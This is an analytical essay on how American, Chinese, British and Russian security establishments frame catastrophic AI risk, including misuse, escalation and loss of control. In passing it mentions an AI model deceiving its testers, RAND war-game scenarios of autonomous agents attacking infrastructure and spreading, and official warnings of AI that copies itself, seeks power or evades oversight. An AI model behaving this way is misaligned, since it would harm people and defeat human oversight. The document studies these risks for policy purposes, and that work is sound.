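# How National Security Elites Come to Frame Catastrophic AI Risk

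## What a threat perception is, and why advanced AI is hard to fit into one

Armed forces and intelligence services in the United States, China, Britain and Russia all study much the same advanced artificial intelligence, but they describe its danger differently. Some officials treat AI mainly as a contest to win, some as a weapon to keep from others, and some as a technology that could escape human control. Governments disagree with one another, and so do agencies within the same government. This is puzzling if one expects capable people who look at the same facts to agree about what is dangerous.

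A threat perception is a judgement that something is able to do serious harm to the state and may do so. Officials who fear a danger that does not exist still have a threat perception, and they may move troops and money because of it. The national security elite are the senior officers, intelligence officials, defence civilians and close advisers who write or approve a state's threat assessments, and their descriptions of threats matter most here.

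A frame is narrower than a threat perception. It is a description of a problem that defines what kind of danger the problem is, who causes it and what would count as a remedy. Two officials can agree that AI might do enormous harm and still want opposite policies, because one sees AI as a rival's weapon and wants to build it first, while the other sees it as machinery that nobody fully understands and wants to slow down and test it.

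### Who writes the assessments

In Washington, the most serious intelligence assessments go to the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. There, the heads of the main departments weigh options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the President. RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated this process with AI as the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played committee members, received a fictional intelligence assessment of an unfolding crisis and had to advise the President.

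Britain publishes more of its procedure. The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). According to the UK Cabinet Office, one edition of the register covered 89 risks in nine groups, ranging from terrorism and state threats to animal disease and industrial accidents. Much less is public about how Chinese or Russian assessments reach the leadership, so any general account of method relies on American and British practice.

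Such a document sets out an institution's official frame, which its members may or may not privately believe. The best evidence on whether they do is a survey of American practitioners.

### Capability and intent

Analysts who assess another state usually ask what it could do and what it intends to do. They need to see both capability and intent to consider it a threat. France has enough nuclear weapons to destroy London, but British planners do not worry about this because they are confident about French intentions. A sect that wants the world to end but owns only two rifles is a police matter, because it lacks the means to threaten a state.

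A 2024 version of the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* turns this into a scoring procedure. For a malicious risk such as a terrorist attack, assessors weigh the attacker's intent, its capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets, and combine them into a single percentage. They score accidents and natural hazards by a different procedure, but plot both kinds of risk on one matrix so that ministers can compare, for example, a bombing with a flood.

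Intent is the harder part to judge. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show a government's plans, which it may not yet have made. The political scientist Robert Jervis put intention at the centre of his work on how states misread one another. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he treated it as the ways a state feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and he pointed out that a government may not itself know what it would do. He also thought that a major Cold War dispute, between those who trusted deterrence and those who feared a spiral of mutual alarm, came down to different perceptions of Soviet intentions much more than to different values or methods of analysis.

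Jervis argued that officials form such a perception by fitting new information into the theories and images they already hold, so to a large extent they see what they expect to see. He developed this argument at book length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the 1968 article, he argued that ambiguous evidence and great confidence in the existing theory both strengthen the effect. He borrowed an illustration from the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who tested people with playing cards whose suits and colours were reversed. People took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first.

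Jervis argued that officials who fit new evidence to their existing beliefs can be reasoning sensibly. Facts make sense only with the help of a theory, and an analyst who revised the theory at every stray report would never learn anything. He gives the case of the astronomer Lalande, who missed discovering Neptune in 1795 because he took it for a star and dismissed its apparent movement, knowing that stars do not move that way. But a scientist who pursued every such anomaly would be overwhelmed by trivia. Jervis made the same point about the 1930s. Churchill fitted each Nazi action to what he already believed about Hitler, just as Chamberlain did, and being right does not show that Churchill was more open-minded about the evidence. On balance, Jervis still thought that decision-makers err more often by clinging to the established view than by abandoning it too quickly.

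Officers still learn the argument. For example, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, has a summary of the 1976 book, with the point about pre-existing beliefs near the top.

Two cautions apply when extending Jervis's argument to AI. He warned that findings about individual minds apply to organisations only with great care, since states are not people. His argument also concerned how governments interpret other governments, not how they interpret a technology. Even so, AI seems to meet his first condition about as well as anything could. Suppose a model deceives its testers in an experiment. One official may see an early sign of machines that will not obey, another may see a software fault that engineers will soon fix, and a third may mostly wonder whether the rival's models do it too. The experiment alone won't settle which of them is right, so each can keep his earlier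 beliefs.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets a lower threshold. It counts an event as catastrophic if it demands the highest level of state response, at first overwhelms that response, and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. It reserves "existential" for events that would defeat every state's ability to respond. Under either definition, there are three routes to catastrophe, which need to be separated because they differ in who, if anyone, wants the harm.

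Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. Biological weapons are the usual example. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same RAND series, describes ten exercises about people using AI models to make new biological threats. The participants were 119 officials, analysts and subject experts.

In an accident or escalation scenario, people use an AI system for an ordinary purpose and it fails or speeds up a crisis they could otherwise have contained. CNAS gives the example of an AI-enabled command and control system that leads two armed forces into an exchange of fire neither side chose.

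Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and nobody has a ready way to regain control. The RAND exercises of 2025 used a scenario of this kind, in which an attack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attack was carried out by autonomous AI agents, not by a government or group. The agents have since spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, for reasons nobody knows.

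Real cases may not fit neatly into one category. The virus in the biological exercises came from an AI model, but the pandemic began with an accidental release, so the scenario mixed misuse with accident. Loss of control is also the most loosely defined of the three categories. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reviewed current usage and found that some writers meant a failure of human oversight, others meant AI that actively undermines its overseers, and very few had first defined control. They propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. People could then lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. This matters for threat assessment because the harm would not require hostile intent from any person or machine.

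### A danger with no adversary

Misuse fits easily into the usual method of assessing an adversary's intentions and capabilities. A terrorist group or hostile state has the intentions, and AI raises its capability. An analyst experienced in chemical weapons can ask the same questions about AI-assisted biology. Escalation fits less well because nobody intends the accident, but it still involves an opposing force whose strength and habits analysts know how to study.

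The method for assessing threats starts with identifying who might attack, but loss of control over AI involves no adversary in the ordinary sense.

The RAND players show what officials might do in that position. In all four runs, they wanted to know early on who was responsible for the attack, and whether China was involved. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's rapid help to lock down networks before the agents spread. They could not do all of this at once. Some measures, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure, made sense whoever was to blame, but the major decisions depended on who was responsible. After the players learned that the attackers were AI agents, they still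 asked about intent, requesting an analysis of the agents' motives and psychology and a way to communicate with them.

This evidence is only suggestive. The organisers invited players to consider attribution in the first turn, so the question did not arise unprompted. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials; the rest were analysts. It is also sensible to ask who is behind an attack when nobody knows yet. But the exercises do show how much of a response depends on the answer to that question, and in this case no human is behind the attack.

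Governments already have a category for dangers without enemies, such as the British procedure's separate track for accidents and hazards. Loss of control could go there, and perhaps will, but it fits awkwardly in either track. Unlike a flood, a capable AI agent might do something close to looking for a way around the defences. It would behave like an adversary in some respects, but it would lack what intelligence services use to read adversaries, such as a doctrine, a leadership with a history, or officials whom a spy could recruit.

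Other dangers before AI have also fit badly into threat perceptions. The RAND paper *Threats Without Threateners?* (Srinivasan, Nemeth and Treverton, 2012) traced climate change, water scarcity and pandemics mostly to people and states acting out of self-interest, without any intent to harm. Stewart Patrick, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations during the COVID-19 pandemic, observed that the attacks of September 2001 had added terrorists to the list of enemies but left intact the assumption that the gravest dangers come from enemies. *An Age of Actorless Threats*, published in Just Security in 2020, argued that American strategy exists to identify, deter or compel armed actors. It asked readers to imagine the response if North Korea had killed 200,000 Americans, as the virus had by then.

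Not everyone sees this as a fault to correct. New America's *Think Small* argued that intelligence agencies, designed to watch the Soviet Union, should do less about new threats of this sort. An agency that takes on such threats may handle them badly and get worse at its original work.

Pandemics and climate change are imperfect comparisons for AI. They mostly build up slowly, which the Just Security article gives as one reason American security policy handles them badly, whereas the RAND scenario unfolds in a week. But the older cases do suggest how a security establishment might handle a danger that has no enemy behind it. It can treat the problem as a technical matter for engineers, or it can link the problem to an adversary. CNAS did both in one document. It listed loss of control among technical safety challenges such as robustness and calibration. It then judged that AI catastrophes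 were especially likely to originate in China, because of the Communist Party's haste, its record in crises and its censorship of news about accidents. That judgement may be fair, but it also associates a danger that has no adversary with a country the security establishment already sees as one.

The choice of frame matters because a remedy for one threat can worsen another. In a May 2025 RAND interview, Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official who helped set up its main AI office, discussed two popular proposals. A crash programme to build the most advanced AI first would serve American leadership but might spur China into a race. A moratorium until the technology is controllable would address the risk of rogue AI, though it might let China take the lead. He added that the technologists who raise the alarm often lack expertise in national security, and that many in the security community have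 not kept up with the technology.

### What needs explaining

Jervis gives a reason to expect officials' prior beliefs to shape how they interpret AI, but he doesn't explain why those beliefs differ between national security establishments. There are five main candidate explanations.

The first explanation is strategic culture, meaning a national security community's lasting beliefs and habits about force and security, which would lead each country to see AI through its own history. The second is socialisation, in which officials take on the beliefs and norms of the people they train, work and negotiate with. The third is rivalry, in which a state's fear of AI depends on its position relative to its competitors and on what it thinks they are building. The fourth is the role of agencies and leaders, in which each agency defines the problem in terms it already knows how to handle and a leader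 decides which definition wins. The fifth is outside persuasion, in which scientists, think tanks and companies bring their own accounts of the danger into government.

Any explanation of threat perception should account for both differences between countries at a given moment and change within one country over time, and it may do well at one and badly at the other. Strategic culture changes slowly, so it may explain a lasting difference between two countries but is unlikely to explain a reversal that takes six months. A new president can produce such a reversal, but the change of president explains little about why the two countries differed for the decade before.

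A threat perception is revised when an establishment changes what it believes about the danger, but a government can change its wording or tactics while its beliefs stay the same. For example, a ministry that starts to use the phrase "loss of control" may have changed its mind, or it may have noticed that its allies now expect the phrase.

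## What four security establishments had said by early 2026

By the end of March 2026, senior officials in Washington, Beijing and London had all warned in public that people could lose control of AI. In Moscow, Vladimir Putin had come close to saying the same in one interview. But officials in each capital had also described AI as a contest between states or as a tool for enemies, and they usually said more about those dangers.

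The four records are very uneven. American intelligence agencies must send Congress a threat assessment every year, and British departments routinely publish a good deal. Chinese and Russian security bodies publish much less, and write part of it for foreign readers. The length of the American record reflects how much Washington publishes and is not evidence that American officials worry more than others.

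### The United States

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commissioners began their *Final Report Executive Summary* by writing that AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber and that even electricity is a poor comparison. They also wrote that the race for AI supremacy is not like the race to the moon, taking for granted that there is a race.

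The commissioners' main remedy was to compete harder. According to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, they wanted the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Half of their strategy concerned defending against AI-related threats, and the other half winning the technology competition.

The commissioners did see a danger in AI-enabled warfare itself. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of fighting with AI, and another on how to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, drew attention to this part of the work just before the final report. He also pointed out that the effort had from the start been a drive for American leadership over rivals, presumably China and Russia. The commissioners advised the United States in the final report to affirm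 that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

The commission came closest to describing a catastrophe when it discussed accidents and escalation, which would result from rival armed forces using unreliable machines. Its report is weak evidence of what serving officers thought, because the commission could only advise and several of its members came from technology companies.

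The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued in October, carries more weight because it gave orders to agencies. It described three dangers. People could misuse AI against the United States, systems without enough protection could cause harm unintentionally, and the government could lose ground to strategic competitors if it adopted the technology too slowly. Biden asked for "responsible speed" to try to address all three at once.

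Biden also told particular agencies which dangers to look for:

- The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, would lead voluntary tests of new models before their release. It had 180 days to try to test at least two.
- The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether AI could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- The Department of Energy would test for nuclear and radiological dangers.
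- For chemical and biological weapons, the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute had 210 days to agree on a plan for future classified tests.

The drafters worried that other governments might mistake the chemical and biological tests for weapons development, and they asked for safeguards against that. This is a practical difficulty with the misuse frame, because testing whether a model can help make a weapon looks a little like making one.

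Loss of control got no programme of its own. The closest items on the institute's list of tests cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of further models with dangerous abilities. The first item leaves open whether the malice would start with a user or with the model.

The deadlines show what the White House wanted, but the agencies may not have met them. A classified annex covered hostile states' use of AI, so the public text may understate how much the drafters thought about adversaries. The memorandum carried out part of a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, kept the idea of testing models for help with cyber attacks and with chemical or biological weapons.

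U.S. intelligence agencies described AI to Congress in their annual threat assessments. The *2024 intelligence community annual threat assessment* (2024) covers AI under "disruptive technology" in a chapter on transnational issues. The analysts expected large economic effects and "unintended consequences", and gave deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons as examples. "Unintended" is a slightly odd word for these, because most are misuse, and people usually make viruses and chemical weapons deliberately.

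The agencies also said that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons, and that Russia was using it to make deepfakes and learning to fool experts with them. The passage on AI contains nothing about systems acting outside human direction. In the following year's assessment, the agencies judged that China had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

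In a March 2026 report, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own section of about a page, ahead of those on military, space, cyber and weapons of mass destruction. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the agencies increasingly described AI in strategic as well as technical terms, and that they left out disinformation, which had been among their main examples two years earlier.

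In the first paragraph on AI, the analysts now called it "essential" that people keep control of the machines and of how AI is used. The next paragraph covered the advantage the United States gains by moving first and the rivals whose progress threatens it. Further on, they wrote that military and intelligence uses carry a risk of "AI autonomy", which engineers must reduce before the systems go into wide use. They named China as the most capable competitor and again gave 2030 as its target for taking the lead.

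This is more a statement of principle than an assessment. The U.S. Intelligence Community did not explain how people might lose control, how likely that is or what the warning signs would be, though the same document gives such detail on missiles and drug smuggling. It also pays surprisingly little attention to misuse. The sections on cyber threats and on weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI, even though the weapons section discusses new biological threats and the accidental release of pathogens.

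These gaps support only limited conclusions. The assessment deals mainly with the coming year, so an analyst who expected loss of control in 2029 would have had a good reason to leave it out. The public version also omits classified judgements. The assessment's purpose is to warn, so the absence of a detailed remedy means little.

Gabbard (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, went further in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. She said that humans must remain in control of machines that may threaten to act autonomously against the interests of the American people. Here the threat is the machine itself, not a foreign government or terrorist using it. She also expected AI to speed up cyber threats, citing an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort governments,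 health services and religious institutions.

The warning about autonomous machines is one sentence in a long statement that starts with the border, drug cartels and terrorism. Gabbard also said she was giving the intelligence community's assessment, not her own opinions. So her testimony is good evidence that the agencies had an official position on human control by March 2026, but little evidence of how seriously she or her analysts took it.

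Two months earlier, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had given a quite different account of the danger. His memorandum of 9 January to senior commanders and officials set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth described military AI as an "arms race" in which the main danger is that American forces adopt the technology too slowly, and he blamed bureaucratic obstacles for much of the delay. In the memorandum's best-known sentence, he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

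AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behavior matches what its developers or users want. If Hegseth meant this, he told the armed forces to accept AI that may not always behave as intended. But he didn't define the word, and he used it in a paragraph about learning speed and cycle times, where it could conceivably mean agreement among Pentagon offices. The sentence is therefore less clear evidence about AI safety than it looks, though on either reading he clearly prioritized speed.

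In the rest of the memorandum, Hegseth turned that priority into instructions. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not in statute. He told officials to remove obstacles in testing, certification, contracting and data sharing, and to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war.

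Hegseth also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. That demand was later at the centre of a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He did not mention the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but he ordered the chief AI office to align all existing AI policy with his memorandum.

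The Department of War's public text mentions neither terrorists with AI-designed pathogens nor AI systems that escape control. It is a plan for adopting a technology, not a threat assessment, and parts of it are in classified annexes, so the omission doesn't show that the department thinks such things cannot happen. Still, it is the document commanders are meant to act on. Within ten weeks, one member of the administration had told commanders to accept the risks of imperfect alignment and another had told senators that humans must stay in control of the machines.

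### China

For years, Xi Jinping has asked for both faster AI development and tighter control of it. In October 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, he called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. He repeated the phrase at another session in April 2025, where he spoke of unprecedented opportunities and risks. There he also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

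State media publish summaries of these meetings rather than transcripts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the discussion was about danger. Translation adds to the uncertainty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When the Party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the phrase could have covered a faulty model, a leak of state data, or a chatbot that produces text the Party dislikes.

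The most explicit Chinese description of catastrophic risk comes from the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260, a civilian standards committee, published in September 2024. The framework separates risks from the technology itself, such as opaque or unreliable models, from risks that come from its use. It covers both misuse and loss of control. It warns that AI could reduce the expertise people need to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans.

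A revised version from September 2025 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and a scheme for grading risks by setting, system capability and scale of use. The remedies are mostly technical and administrative (testing, monitoring, traceability and emergency response), but they also include international cooperation.

The framework is guidance, not law, and it came out with an English version. TC260 presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a plainly diplomatic document that Xi had announced in October 2023. In the initiative, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control and for states to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it. It also objected to exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, so American policy is part of the problem the initiative describes. All this gives some reason to suspect that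 Beijing wrote the framework for foreign readers. But TC260 also writes technical standards for Chinese companies, which would have reason to read the framework closely.

Chinese officials have accepted similar language in agreements with other governments. At the British AI summit in November 2023, China joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. A year later, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments by diplomats and leaders don't reveal the security services' private assessments.

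The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has mostly warned the public about more immediate dangers. On its WeChat account, opened in 2023, it has told readers that staff can leak secrets when they put sensitive documents into AI tools. In August 2025 it warned about "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the material that a model learns from. The ministry blames foreign spies, criminals and careless citizens, and urges readers to be vigilant and call its hotline. But these posts are meant to educate the public, and the ministry has little reason to discuss self-replicating AI in them, even if its analysts study it.

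The military record is separate and mostly concerns how to fight with AI. The 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and Xi told the Party congress in 2022 that the armed forces should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. The adversary in this record is an opposing force with better technology, and the proposed remedy is to catch up.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read dozens of Chinese defence articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found authors who worried about poor data, untrustworthy systems and escalation. Their worries resemble those of the American commission and mostly concern accidents in war rather than machines that pursue their own aims. But articles in military journals are opinions that editors have allowed into print, not doctrine, and foreign analysts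 choose which ones to translate.

Foreign ministry papers are hard to place in this division. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, Chinese diplomats said that humans must remain in control of military AI and that states should not use it to seek absolute military advantage. The paper's subject is military, but civilians wrote it for other governments, so it is weak evidence of what officers in the People's Liberation Army believe.

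### Britain

A civilian department also produced Britain's most detailed account of catastrophic risk. In October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, which covered the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks and the loss of human control over AI. The department acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. In a companion paper, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from misaligned or uncontrolled future systems.

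A third paper looked only as far as 2025 and dealt with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It concluded that this technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. The two judgements are compatible because they cover different periods, but someone could easily quote one paper or the other to argue that the British government did or didn't fear extinction.

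Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took a middle course in a speech that month. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it. To address the risk, he set up the AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models and proposed discussing the results with other governments, including China's.

In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

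The new name emphasised misuse, but the institute kept working on loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included results on whether models could copy themselves, as well as on cyber and biological risks. The renaming is therefore good evidence that ministers wanted a different emphasis, but poor evidence that the institute's scientists had changed their minds.

British security agencies have mostly talked about misuse. As might be expected of an agency that defends networks, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years.

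Ken McCallum, the director general of the domestic security service MI5, went beyond this in his annual threat speech of October 2025. He first described familiar kinds of misuse. Terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda and reconnaissance, he said, and hostile states were trying to use it for election interference and cyber attacks. He then raised the possible future risk of autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight and control. He said he was not predicting a Hollywood film plot and that AI might never mean any harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could do.

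The speech matters because the head of a service that investigates spies and terrorists raised a danger that might involve neither. McCallum said that MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about the problem, but he announced no new power, budget or investigation. He was also addressing the public, in the part of the speech about the future.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, used her first major speech in December 2025 to discuss technology more broadly, including how power was passing from states to companies and individuals, and who would guide powerful technologies wisely. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 treated AI mainly as a way to make British forces faster and more lethal. So Britain too had a defence establishment that wanted to adopt AI quickly and a security service that had warned about losing control of it, although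 no British minister had put the choice as bluntly as Hegseth did.

### Russia

In September 2017, Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In the same talk, he said that AI brings threats that are hard to predict, and that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly on it. People quote the first remark, his best known on AI, as a statement of Russian ambition. It may reflect fear of American dominance as much as ambition, since a country that expects to come first has little need to worry about monopolies.

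Putin came closest to warning about loss of control in February 2024, in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said that nobody could stop research on AI or genetics, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. He expected states to agree on international rules once they felt threatened by uncontrolled development, as nuclear powers had done after they recognised the danger of their weapons. "Uncontrolled development" most naturally means unregulated research rather than machines that escape their operators. He was also answering a foreign interviewer's question, and might not have raised the matter unprompted.

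At home, Putin more often describes dependence on foreign AI as the danger. At a Moscow AI conference in November 2023, he complained that Western systems could ignore or erase Russian culture. At the same event two years later, he argued that Russia needed its own language models to protect its sovereignty. In his account, Western companies and governments cause the harm, and domestic technology is the remedy. He treats this dependence as a security threat, but it doesn't belong to any of the three routes to catastrophe.

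The main outlet for Russian military theory is *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), a defence ministry journal. Its articles discuss AI chiefly as a means of speeding up command decisions and controlling drones and other unmanned vehicles. English-language readers depend heavily on a few specialists, such as Samuel Bendett of the American research organisation CNA, to find and translate this material. The articles show what some officers want to publish, but reveal little about what the General Staff tells the president.

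Russian diplomats have resisted new international limits on autonomous weapons. They argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. In 2023 Russia voted against a United Nations resolution that expressed concern about such weapons. This position could reflect indifference to the risk or a wish to keep useful weapons during a war.

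Russia has no public equivalent of the American threat assessment or the British risk papers. The public record doesn't show whether Russian intelligence chiefs have thought hard about loss of control and kept it secret, or have hardly considered it.

### The four records compared

The table shows what each body emphasized most in public up to the end of March 2026. Several put more weight on another danger, such as falling behind a rival, than on the three routes to catastrophe.

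| Body | Route or other danger | Who or what causes it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NSCAI, 2021 | Falling behind; accident or escalation in war | China and Russia; unreliable systems | Compete harder; build reliable systems; keep nuclear decisions human |
| US: White House, 2024 | Misuse; accident; falling behind | Hostile users; weak safeguards; competitors | Test models and adopt AI at "responsible speed" |
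| US: U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026 | Losing the lead; loss of control, briefly | China; autonomous machines | Keep the lead and keep humans in control |
| US: Department of War, 2026 | Moving too slowly | Adversaries; American bureaucracy | Field new models fast and remove obstacles |
| China: Party leaders and TC260 | Misuse; loss of control; dependence on foreign technology | Criminals and terrorists; future AI systems; foreign monopolies | State oversight, testing, emergency response and self-reliance |
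| China: Ministry of State Security | Leaks and corrupted data | Foreign spies, criminals and careless users | Public vigilance |
| China: military sources | Falling behind; accident or escalation | Better-equipped opponents; unreliable systems | Faster development of intelligent weapons |
| Britain: science department and AI institute | Misuse; loss of control | Criminals, terrorists and states; future AI systems | Test models and work with other governments |
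| Britain: MI5 | Misuse; loss of control as a future risk | Terrorists and states; autonomous AI | Investigate present threats and study future ones |
| Russia: president | Dependence on foreign AI; uncontrolled development, briefly | Western companies and governments; research without rules | Russian models now, perhaps international rules later |
| Russia: military journals | Falling behind in war | Opposing armed forces | AI for command and unmanned vehicles |

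## The case for strategic culture

According to the strategic culture explanation, the four countries differ because their security establishments learned different lessons about force, technology and control long before large language models existed. If this is right, a Russian general and an American general could read the same test results, reason equally well and still fear different things.

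### Soviet planners and limited nuclear war

In the 1970s, American planners worked on options for limited nuclear war. A president would fire a few weapons at selected targets, hold the rest back and count on Soviet leaders to notice the restraint and return it. The plan could work only if Soviet officers understood a small nuclear strike as Americans meant it.

In the RAND report *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), the political scientist Jack Snyder traced a distinctively Soviet approach to strategy to the country's history, institutions and politics. He argued that American ideas about limited war conflicted with deep Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might ignore American notions of restraint when they chose targets and weapons. In his account, members of a security community pick up such beliefs from each other through teaching and imitation.

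Snyder cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology and circumstances changed, and that the temptations and constraints of a crisis might matter independently of doctrine. Some Americans were less careful. In the early 1980s, they justified plans for fighting a nuclear war by claiming that Russian history had given the Soviet army a preference for striking first.

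### Whether the theory can fail

Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote about national styles in nuclear planning, made a broader claim than Snyder. In *Strategic culture as context*, Gray (1999) defined culture as the lasting ideas, attitudes, traditions and habits that a security community passes on, and its preferred ways of operating. He counted behaviour as part of culture because the people who act have already absorbed that culture. He wrote that Germans "cannot help but be Germans", whether they fight the war they would prefer or the one they have to fight.

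Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, had objected in 1995 that nobody could test such a theory. If culture includes what a state does, then whatever the state does will fit its culture. Gray's own example shows the problem. He thought Britain had an overwhelmingly maritime strategic culture, but it sent a huge army to fight in France in the First World War. Gray answered that culture explains why the role felt so alien to the British, but not why they took it on. That may be true, but it means that no British decision in the war could have counted against his theory.

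In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston measured culture separately from behaviour so that he could test whether one affected the other. He first analysed ancient Chinese military texts to see whether they ranked the basic choices, such as attack, defence and accommodation, in a consistent order. He then looked for the same ranking in Ming dynasty officials' arguments about the Mongols between 1368 and 1644, and compared it with what the dynasty did. The theory could have failed at any stage, since the texts might have contradicted one another, officials might have ignored them, or policy might not have followed the ranking.

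Strategic culture passed its most careful test, Johnston's study of Ming China, but the results only modestly support using the theory to explain why Beijing and Washington disagree about AI. Johnston found that officials professed a Confucian tradition that preferred accommodation, while a harsher tradition that assumed constant conflict and favoured force guided their decisions. Ming rulers also attacked more readily when they were strong, much as a theory of relative power would predict. Johnston concluded that strategic cultures may differ less between nations than supporters of the idea think.

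Gray thought Johnston had misunderstood the subject itself, like a doctor who treats body and mind as entirely separable. He conceded that some early writing, including his own, had been "perilously tautological", but he argued that governments mostly need help interpreting another state's behaviour, and that they can use culture to do this without predicting what the state will do next. Johnston replied in *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999) that he and Gray agreed on a good deal, including that strategic cultures are more than a by-product of material power.

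Poore (2003), in *What is the context*, criticised both Gray and Johnston. Gray said that all strategic behaviour is cultural, but he also treated geography and other material conditions as separate influences. He also thought that people under pressure fall back on "cultural instinct", which implies that they are less cultural at other times. Johnston wanted to measure cultures, but Poore doubted that he could do so without first assuming that each has a fixed essence. Poore preferred Gray's approach without the exceptions, and accepted that the circularity was inevitable.

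If Gray is right, strategic culture may help a British analyst understand a Russian statement, but it cannot be tested against rivalry or agency politics as an explanation of AI policy, because no evidence could favour them over it. Johnston's version can be tested this way, since evidence could count against it. An analyst who uses it has to use sources older than the AI policy to establish what officials believed, say what those beliefs predict, and find cases where the other explanations predict something else.

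Practitioners have not settled on Johnston's version. *Strategic Culture* (Kuznar 2023), a report on how the concept bears on deterrence, includes "patterned behaviors" in its definition, which brings back the circularity. An earlier American defence study, also called *Strategic Culture*, conceded that the field had no codified theory, and its contributors agreed on little beyond including culture among the variables.

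### From a national experience to an official frame

The mechanism starts with an experience that marks a whole security community, as the German invasion of June 1941 marked Soviet leaders. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), the invasion intensified older Russian memories of attack from central Europe. Both governments were thinking about nuclear weapons, but American planners worried about long-range attack, while the Kremlin at first concentrated on its neighbourhood and feared a rebuilt German army with nuclear artillery.

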